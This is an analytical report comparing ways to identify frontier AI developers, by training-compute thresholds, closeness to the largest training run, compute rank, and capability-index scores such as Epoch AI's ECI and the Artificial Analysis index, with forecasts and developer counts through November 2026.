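Whether a model is above 10^26 FLOP can also depend on which operations are counted. The usual formula, based on parameters and training data, covers the main training run, or pretraining. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training process adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts and learning from them both take computation, so the total also depends on the number and length of the attempts, which developers rarely publish.

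Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has published data that separate pretraining from reinforcement learning. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, against 149 for o3. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps mean little, but the settings can't easily explain a gap of ten points or more.

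A FLOP total that covered only pretraining would leave out most of the training that made o3 better than GPT-4.5. The omission mattered less in 2024, when fine-tuning usually added very little compute. Transformer reported that by the time of GPT-5, the cost of effective post-training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. If Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 covers only pretraining, further training that used about half as much compute would put the model above 10^26 FLOP.

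Reinforcement learning belongs in a total meant to describe how much work went into a model, because it changes the model permanently and the developer can measure it. Anthropic seems to count it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that McCandlish confirmed the company's figures include reinforcement learning.

The case for counting the computation a model uses while answering is much weaker. That amount depends on how many people use the model and how long it spends on each question, so a popular but mediocre model could cross the threshold months after release, while a powerful model that its developer kept private might never cross it. However, a total that counts only training won't reflect the better answers a developer can get by letting a model think for longer.

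Computation used to produce training data is a harder case. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model's total will then leave out the much larger run that trained the large model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but outsiders seldom have such a statement. The EU's approach, which includes synthetic data generation, would count the operations used to write the answers, but not necessarily those used to train the larger model.

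Even for pretraining alone, compute estimates based on hardware depend on the number format used. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, and a FLOP total normally counts each operation as one in either format. An outsider who knows which chips a developer used and for how long, but not the number format, can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

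In the backslashN thread, a commenter called Vladimir_Nesov said he had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit format. After the company's statement, he guessed instead that it had used half as much hardware and 16-bit numbers. Those two changes cut his estimate to roughly 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, from well above the threshold to just below it.

### Epoch AI's projection

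In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP in each year to 2030. It counted only announced models that were "notable", meaning state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important. Epoch AI left forecasting the number of developers to later work.

The calculation starts with the largest training run of each year. Its size depends on hardware spending, computing speed per dollar, and the run's duration. Spending had been growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI expected speed per dollar to grow about 1.3-fold a year and duration to grow about 1.13-fold a year from a starting point of 100 days. Multiplying these rates gives growth of about 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical rate of 4.6-fold that Epoch AI used for its median scenario.

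The other three inputs determine how many models come close enough to the largest run to pass the threshold. They are the total number of notable models each year, the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and how compute was spread across models between 2010 and 2024. Epoch AI drew random samples from the resulting distribution and counted the models above each threshold.

Its three scenarios differ in hardware spending, the total number of models and the number near the largest run.

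| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends, with about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after the first ones above 10^26, and number more than 100 by 2030. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building, but disappointing progress then stops spending from growing. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon, and many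 companies train models with nearly as much compute as the largest.

Epoch AI lowered its spending assumptions after checking how much electricity the training runs would need. Its median assumption for 2030 had been roughly $300 billion and its aggressive one $2 trillion. Even after the cut, training in the aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considered possible but unlikely.

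The number of models close to the largest run affects the near-term results most. By 2030 it will hardly matter, because 10^26 FLOP will be far below the largest run. Most models above the threshold will then be far from the frontier, so a list that has grown to 235 models would be of little use for identifying frontier developers.

Epoch AI tested the approach by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. Across the four highest thresholds, the predictions were off by an average of five models, or 8.5 when they used data only up to 2019. An error of five is small relative to a projected total of 235, but it is half of the 10 models projected by 2026 in the median scenario.

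### Which models have passed 10^26 since

At the start of 2026, the Epoch AI table has only three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4), while the median scenario has about 10. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. It also estimated that frontier training compute was growing roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, there would have been a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Either growth has slowed or the largest recent runs are missing from the public record, and there is evidence for both.

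Developers had enough hardware for larger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Using Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, that is at least 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP a month, enough to pass 10^26 in about a week and 10^27 in about two and a half months. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 site to more than double this capacity by the end of 2026. But using a whole data centre for one run would leave none of its capacity for experiments or customers, and You had predicted that no developer would do a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

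Companies keep most of the relevant training compute figures secret. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the models tracked by the website Our World in Data have no compute estimate, and that most of those are frontier models. Almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a rough estimate, and no company has directly published the figure for any model on her timeline of leading models. Ritchie argues that the companies could release these numbers immediately, since they already need them for reports to regulators.

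Well-informed people can disagree about training compute by an order of magnitude. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposed a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP, arguing that it would raise costs for smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. Four days later, Anthropic said that most of its models that year were below 10^26 FLOP.

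Both could be right if Sacks had only the largest models in mind. In the backslashN thread, Vladimir_Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its 2026 models, so its largest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could still be above the threshold. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably is too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it. He uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as an illustrative figure for the first Fable 5 model and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger training run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. These are one commenter's inferences from hardware and prices, and he had just cut his estimate for the Opus 4 series by a factor of four because of Anthropic's statement.

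This threshold is hard to apply when a model's training compute is not public, as is the case for the best current model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, but Anthropic has not said whether training the model took more than 10^26 FLOP. Google and Meta are just as hard to classify, because the Epoch AI table has no compute figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro or for Meta's Muse Spark.

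The cumulative count of two developers is therefore best read as a minimum. Anthropic probably belongs in it, and Google and Meta may as well, which would bring the total to five. The highest published estimate for a Chinese developer is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, so on present evidence a threshold of 10^26 excludes all Chinese developers.

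## Closeness to the largest training run

A threshold tied to the largest training run rises whenever a developer sets a new record, so it doesn't go out of date as the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP has. The usual version covers any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still reported fivefold yearly growth in training compute in November 2026. At that rate, a developer that matched the leader and then stopped scaling up would fall below a tenth of the leader's compute in about 17 months.

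Epoch AI's own "frontier model" label also shifts as the largest models grow, but it uses rank instead of distance from the largest. It covers models that were among the five largest when released. Until recently, the cutoff was the ten largest.

### How many models stay near the leader

In April 2025, Kumar (University of Edinburgh) and Manning (Centre for the Governance of AI) published a forecast that compares fixed and relative thresholds. They estimated how many models would exceed the legal thresholds of the time, which were 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule.

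The forecast starts from Epoch AI's data on notable models released between 2017 and 2023. It projects how much compute developers will use for training in each year to 2028, then divides each year's total among models of different sizes, following the historical pattern and assuming a share for the largest model. It then counts the models above each threshold. Because the inputs are uncertain, the results are given as medians with 90% intervals.

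| Threshold | What the figure counts | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | All models released so far | 23 at the end of 2024, 165 at the end of 2028 | 103–306 at the end of 2028 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | All models released so far | 0 at the end of 2024, 81 at the end of 2028 | 45–148 at the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run | New models in one year | 14–16 in each year from 2025 to 2028 | Roughly 6–35 |
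| Within a factor of 3.2 of the largest run | New models in one year | 6–8 in each year from 2025 to 2028 | |

The fixed-threshold figures are running totals and the relative ones are yearly additions, so the 165 can't be compared directly with the 14–16. Going from 23 to 165 models in four years means adding about 36 a year, and going from 0 to 81 means adding about 20. Adding 14–16 a year would also produce a growing total, of about 60 models over the same four years. The number added each year rises under a fixed threshold but stays about the same under a relative one.

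All these figures count models, and fifteen models a year could come from fifteen developers or from three.

### Why the forecast is so stable

Part of the stability follows from how the forecast works. If developers use twice as much compute for training in a given year and divide it among models in the same proportions, every model's training compute doubles, and so does the threshold. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays the same. However fast total compute grows, it therefore has no effect on that number.

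The answer depends instead on *s*, the share of the year's training compute that goes to the largest run. To simplify the calculation, suppose that models near the frontier use between a tenth of the largest run's compute and all of it, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. (This fits the forecast reasonably well, since about half of the models within a factor of 10 of the largest run are also within a factor of 3.2.) The average model in that range then uses about 39% as much compute as the largest. If these models together use nearly all of the year's training compute, there are about 1/(0.39 × *s*) of them.

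If the largest run takes 5% of each year's training compute, the formula gives 51 models, and if it takes 50%, the formula gives five. When Kumar and Manning varied this share in their full model, they got 56 and five. Working backwards from their median of 14–16 models gives a share of about 17%.

A forecast of a flat count thus depends mostly on assuming that training compute will stay about as concentrated as it has been. That is a weakness if the count is meant to show whether the industry is becoming more concentrated. The share rises and the count falls if two or three companies put most of the world's training compute into enormous runs, and the opposite happens if many companies can afford large runs.

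Epoch AI's own projection used the same factor of ten, but its historical median was three models a year in data going back to 2010. Epoch found a weak upward trend of 11% a year, which gives 11 models in 2030 and implies six or seven in 2025, fewer than half as many as Kumar and Manning forecast. The different periods covered probably explain much of the gap, because the count rose rapidly from 2019. Epoch's scenarios for 2030 range from three models to 56, which reflects the uncertainty about future concentration better than a narrow band around 15.

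### Checking the forecast against past years

Kumar and Manning tested their method by retrodiction, "forecasting" past years and comparing the results with what happened. The actual numbers of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. They average about 13, close to the forecast for later years, and all four are inside the 90% interval of roughly 6–35.

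But the method was fitted to data that included these four years, so the test shows only that it can describe the past. The actual counts also vary much more than the forecast medians. The largest is nearly three times the smallest, and they fell for two years in a row. A median of 14–16 is the middle of many possible outcomes for each year, so the real counts will vary much more from year to year.

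Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models can be used to check later years. The largest known run throughout 2024 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5.0 × 10^24. All 19 models on the list that developers announced in 2024 are above that, as are Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and Amazon's Nova Pro, for a total of at least 21. In the first half of 2025, when Grok-3 mostly set the threshold, between five and eight new models qualified, depending on three that have no numerical estimate. Doubling that gives 10–16 for the full year, in line with the forecast.

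The fixed-threshold forecast has also held up so far. Its median forecast was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, which matches the count on Epoch AI's list by announcement date. The match is less impressive than it looks because most of those models were already public when the forecast came out.

### Which developers are within a factor of ten

A tenth of Grok-3's estimated training compute is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The table compares Grok-3 with each developer's largest model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, this time including speculative estimates.

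| Developer | Largest model with an estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok-3's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 7.2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth (in training) | 5.2 × 10^25 | 8.8 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 9.2 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 13 |
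| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | 18 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 22 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 26 |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | 42 |
| Aramco | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | 42 |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 46 |

Five developers are within a factor of ten of the largest training run: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Most people would have named these five in 2025, which supports the rule. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP included only two of them, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP added seven other companies.

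Two of the five developers only just qualify, though, and for doubtful reasons. Google qualifies through a model from December 2023, and Meta through one it was still training. Counting only models released in the past twelve months would leave three developers. Google's exclusion would almost certainly be due to missing data, since at least one of the newer Gemini models without a compute estimate was probably above the threshold. Meta has a weaker case for inclusion, because its largest released model, Llama 3.1-405B, used less than a tenth of Grok-3's training compute.

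Anthropic more clearly meets this threshold than the 10^26 FLOP one, because even the low end of Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, is above this threshold.

The only reason to set the cutoff at a factor of ten is that ten is a round number. A factor of 3.2 would leave only xAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic would qualify by only a few percent, based on a speculative estimate. A factor of 20 would include seven developers, adding Zhipu and ByteDance, and a factor of 32 would include nine. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* uses a much looser relative threshold as one way for a model to count as "notable". The model must have cost at least 1% as much to train as the most expensive model to date, with a minimum of $1 million. That is sensible for a database meant to be broad, but far too loose for a list of frontier developers.

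### How one large run changes the count

A single release can sharply reduce the number of developers that qualify. At the end of 2024, when Gemini 1.0 Ultra was still the largest known run, at least 13 developers had a model above the threshold of a tenth of its compute. They were the eleven with a model above 10^25 FLOP, plus Alibaba and Amazon. When xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the threshold rose about ninefold, and on Epoch AI's figures only xAI and Google were then above it. OpenAI crossed the new threshold later that month with GPT-4.5, Meta in April when it announced Behemoth, and Anthropic in May with Claude Opus 4.

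The count of developers therefore fell from 13 to two and rose back to five in about three months. None of the eleven that dropped out in February had lost a model, staff or chips, but anyone reading only the count would have concluded that the industry had suddenly shrunk to two developers.

Grok-3 was not far above the long-run trend. Gemini 1.0 Ultra had held the record for about 14 months, and at fivefold growth a year the record would have risen about sevenfold in that time. The swing was so large because the record didn't change for more than a year, while other developers caught up with it, and then rose by more than a year's growth at once. The record is likely to keep rising in steps, because a developer builds a new cluster and then trains one much larger model on it.

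Part of Grok-3's lead may also have come from an error in the data. In Epoch AI's revised figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the largest run in early 2025, with Grok-3 close behind, and the threshold would have been 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI gives the same figure for Llama 3.1-405B, so whether Meta qualified would depend on rounding.

With a relative threshold, a wrong estimate for the largest run affects every developer, whereas with a fixed threshold, a wrong estimate affects only the developer of that model. Transformer reported in 2025 that some people thought xAI might have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, a claim it called dubious, while other estimates were closer to 10^26. If the run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and only xAI and Anthropic would meet it out of the twelve developers on the mid-2025 list. If the run used 10^26, Claude Opus 4 would become the largest run, the threshold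 would fall to 1.5 × 10^25, and nine developers would meet it.

The estimate for the candidate is also uncertain. If each of the two estimates is within a factor of ten of the truth 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the ratio between them is only reliable to within a factor of about 26. That is wider than the factor of ten the rule is meant to measure.

The count also depends on whether the rule compares a model with the largest run at the time of its release or with the largest run today. Kumar and Manning count a model in the year it comes out, against the largest run to date. A developer that qualified in 2024 would stay in a cumulative count however large xAI's later runs were, so the cumulative count in mid-2025 would be at least 13. Comparing every model with Grok-3 gives five developers. The second method better describes who is at the frontier now, but under it a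 single release can remove most developers from the list.

### When the largest run is not the best model

A more basic objection is that the developer with the largest run may not have the best model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. The paper lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of these state-of-the-art models. It used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fourteenth of Grok-3's compute, so it would not count as near the frontier by this measure.

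The main reason for the gap was a change in training methods. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. If it is even approximately right, a developer that adopted the new methods early could use about a tenth of the compute of the largest run without falling behind in capability.

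Under a relative threshold, a company can raise the threshold for everyone else by spending more, even if it gets little for the money. In the same Transformer article, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result with Grok 4. In his view, better algorithms are hard to develop, while spending money is easy.

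The rule does at least include GPT-5, which a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss. Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, which puts the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, below GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10^25. But if leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks said, the true threshold is about 10^26. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 are below that, so Anthropic would have to qualify through its largest models.

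### Ranking models instead of measuring the gap

A rule based on rank avoids having to choose how close a model must be to the largest training run. Epoch AI labels a model as frontier if its training compute is in the top ten of all models released up to that point. The model keeps the label even if later releases push it out of the top ten.

The number of models currently in the top ten is always ten, but the number that have ever been in it keeps growing. One Epoch AI analysis of training times counted a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest when published. It included 38 such models released after 2020, even after leaving out those whose training time was unknown.

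Epoch AI adopted the top ten when it updated its analysis of training compute growth with data up to May 2024. Its 2022 definition had covered models whose training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average, on a logarithmic scale, within a two-year window. If compute follows a bell curve on that scale, about 22% of models qualify, so adding many small models to the database lowers the average and allows more models to qualify. It switched because the top ten was less sensitive to outliers and small models, and better matched its intuitive idea of a frontier model.

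For models released between 2010 and May 2024, the old definition gives growth of 3.7-fold a year, and the top-ten definition gives 5.3-fold. Epoch AI also tried every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, and the growth rate barely changed, staying between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year.

An unusually large run distorts a rank rule less than a relative threshold because it takes up only one place. Under a rank rule, Grok-3 would have pushed out one model instead of removing eleven developers. Outliers can still distort analyses that use the list. Epoch AI left out two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including them would have lowered its estimate of growth since about 2018 from 4.2-fold a year to 3.3-fold.

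Epoch AI has changed the number of places more than once. Its definition used five in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a clarification of the criterion that May, without giving the details, and by September the number was ten. It was still ten in July 2026, but by October it was five again, and Epoch AI's database page still used five in November, so the older documentation that gives ten is out of date. The number matters a good deal for counting developers, but hardly at all for measuring growth, as the test with 5 to 20 places showed.

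### How many developers fit into ten places

The ten largest models with estimates on the mid-2025 list came from six developers. Anthropic had three (Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), OpenAI and Meta had two each, and xAI, Google and Zhipu had one each. The largest model used an estimated 13 times as much training compute as the tenth largest. The relative threshold allows only a factor of ten, which is why Zhipu qualifies under a top-ten rule but not under that threshold.

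Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth are the first four models on the list. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4 tie for fifth, each with an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A list cut to five models therefore covers five developers if it includes Google's Gemini, but only four if it includes Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic already has Claude Opus 4 on it.

A developer with many large models can keep others out of the top ten. If Claude Opus 4 had been Anthropic's only large model, Anthropic would have held two fewer places, and these would have gone to xAI's Grok-2 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro. ByteDance would have become the seventh developer in the top ten without training anything new. A fall in the number of developers could therefore mean that some had dropped back, or only that the leaders had started releasing more models. One company could even release ten record-breaking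 models in a row and become the only frontier developer, even if a rival's best model was a few percent smaller.

Listing only each developer's largest model would solve this, but a top ten would then always contain ten developers, including some that nobody would call frontier. On the mid-2025 list, NVIDIA would be ninth and either Huawei or Aramco, which have the same estimate, would be tenth.

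Models without estimates could change the top ten much more. If all eight OpenAI and Google models with no figure for training compute had used more than GPT-4.5, they would have taken eight of the ten places, and Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would have taken the other two. The top ten would then have included four developers instead of six. That is unlikely, since three of the eight are video generators, but two or three of the others could easily have been large enough to push Zhipu out of the top ten.

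Ranking models at the time of release also correctly distinguishes early developers near the frontier from later ones that used similar compute but were behind it. Inflection-2, released in November 2023, was one of four models above 10^25 FLOP that developers had announced by the end of that year, so it must have been in the top five when it came out. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, released in 2025, took slightly more compute but was well outside the top ten, because more than a dozen larger models already existed.

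The result also depends on which models the rule ranks against each other. To compare Chinese and other developers, Epoch AI made a separate running top ten for each group, which gave 49 language and multimodal models from China since 2018 and 60 from elsewhere. Separate rankings work well for comparing growth rates, but they can't show whether any Chinese developer is at the frontier, because a Chinese top ten always contains ten models, however far behind they are. In the combined ranking for mid-2025, one Chinese developer qualified as frontier, with GLM-4-Plus in joint ninth place.

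Secrecy about training compute is now the biggest practical problem for the label, because a model can't be ranked without a compute estimate. Epoch AI's later table covers releases up to May 2026, but the newest model in it with an estimate high enough for the top five at release is GPT-5, from August 2025. On those figures, no developer released a frontier model in the next nine months, although the best scores on capability tests kept rising.

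## Distance from the leading model on benchmarks

A rule based on benchmark scores counts a developer as frontier if its best model scores within a set distance of the best model from any developer. Anyone with access to a model can test it, even if the company keeps its training compute secret, so the rule can classify many recent models that have no compute estimate.

One benchmark isn't enough to measure how far a model is behind the leading one, because models have different strengths. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models then get nearly everything right, and their scores are too similar to distinguish them. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. The main examples are Epoch AI's ECI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combine their benchmarks in very different ways.

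### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model doesn't need a score on all of them. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, A and C can be compared through B's results even if they never took the same test. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own runs and the rest from official leaderboards and other primary sources.

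The statistics come from item response theory, which researchers in education developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. The steeper benchmark separates models well when their capabilities are near its difficulty, but barely separates models that are all far above it or all far below it.

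Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the test results. A model gets a high ECI by doing well on benchmarks where other capable models score poorly.

The formula would give the same predictions if every capability and difficulty were 100 points higher, so Epoch AI has to fix the ECI scale by convention. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. ECI scores have no upper limit.

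In the current version, each score has a 90% credible interval for the model's position relative to the two anchors, which themselves have no uncertainty. The May 2026 table used an older method, in which Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results, refitted the index each time, and recorded how much the scores moved. In that table, even the anchor GPT-5 has an interval (146.4 to 157.6).

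### Counting developers in May 2026

The table below takes each developer's highest-scoring model from Epoch AI's table of 28 May 2026.

| Developer | Best model with a score | ECI | Interval | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 155.8–167.5 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 154.4–164.9 | 2.72 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.18 | 153.1–164.1 | 3.17 |
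| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.11 | 151.5–163.7 | 4.24 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 154.28 | 148.0–160.7 | 5.07 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 148.4–159.3 | 7.75 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.16 | 147.0–159.1 | 9.19 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.94 | 147.6–157.1 | 9.41 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | 147.44 | 143.6–154.3 | 11.91 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.46 | 143.3–152.5 | 12.89 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 135.43 | 126.5–140.4 | 23.92 |

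The next table shows how many developers fall within each of four cut-offs, with a lowest and highest count to reflect the uncertainty in their scores. The lowest count includes only developers whose whole interval is inside the cut-off, and the highest includes any developer whose interval reaches it. Both counts treat OpenAI's score as exact.

| Cut-off | Count | Developers added at this cut-off | Lowest and highest count |
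|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | 2–8 |
| 8 points | 6 | xAI, Moonshot | 4–10 |
| 10 points | 8 | Alibaba, Z.ai | 4–10 |
| 15 points | 10 | MiniMax, DeepSeek | 8–10 |

With a cutoff of 5 points behind the leading model, only OpenAI and Google are certain to qualify on this reading. Anthropic and Meta could drop out, and xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai could come in.

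These ranges probably exaggerate the uncertainty. Most of the intervals, including GPT-5's, extend much further up than down. This suggests that the models share much of the error, so a refit that raises Kimi K2.6 would usually raise GPT-5.5 Pro too. To allow for this, Epoch AI compares two models within the same refit to judge which is better. It estimated that the average gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was 8 points for January to May 2026, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That interval is much narrower than those for single models, partly because the gap is averaged over five months.

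xAI misses the 5-point cut-off by only 0.07 points, and Moonshot meets the 8-point one by only 0.25. xAI's exclusion also depends on which OpenAI model it is compared with. The leading model is GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computation on each answer. Against the standard GPT-5.5, which scores 158.22, xAI would be 3.9 points behind, and the number of developers within 5 points would rise to five.

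The only wide gap in the ranking is the 11 points between DeepSeek and Mistral. Because of this gap, any cut-off from 13 to 23 points behind the leading model gives ten developers. That count is the most stable, but ten is a lot of developers to call frontier. A cut-off between 5.1 and 7.7 points gives five, but no wide gap separates a smaller leading group from the rest.

### The same count on a second index

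The Artificial Analysis index is simpler. The company, which tests AI models independently, runs its own set of tests and takes a weighted average of the scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work (such as multi-week business projects), coding, science, and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights itself, whereas the ECI derives each test's influence from the data.

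A third-party copy of the ranking, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), is dated 31 May, three days after Epoch AI's table. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 60, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max with 57 each. Four developers, including Anthropic, were within 5 points of the top score, the same number as on the ECI, but with Alibaba instead of Meta. The top ten models all scored at least 54, and none was from Meta.

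Part of this difference arises because Epoch AI's table lists Qwen3.7-Max without a score, so Alibaba's position there depends on an older model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within 5 points of the leading model on both indices, and five developers in all were within 5 points on at least one.

The published scores for late 2026 cover the top of the ranking but not every developer. When version 5 came out on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

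Scores rose quickly over the next three weeks. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, which gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 62. On 18 November, Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis.

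| Ranking | Leader | Developers within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, 159.35 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta |
| Artificial Analysis 4.0, 31 May 2026 | Anthropic, 61 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba |
| Artificial Analysis 4.3, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 53 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| Artificial Analysis 5.0, 27 October 2026 | Anthropic, 58 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
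| Artificial Analysis 5.0.1, 18 November 2026 | Anthropic, 65 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

The September row uses the results Artificial Analysis published with version 4.3. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, exactly 5 points behind the leaders, so Meta's place depends on rounding.

Widening the November cut-off to 10 points would probably add no developers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had scores above 50 on 27 October, so Meta, xAI and Alibaba would each have needed a much better model within three weeks to qualify. Moonshot was 19 points behind the new leader. Mistral was 39 points behind, based on the 26.0 that Raschka (2026) recorded for Mistral Large 4 on 2 November. Raschka's gallery had version 5 totals for only 15 of its 110 models, so a full count by developer wasn't yet possible.

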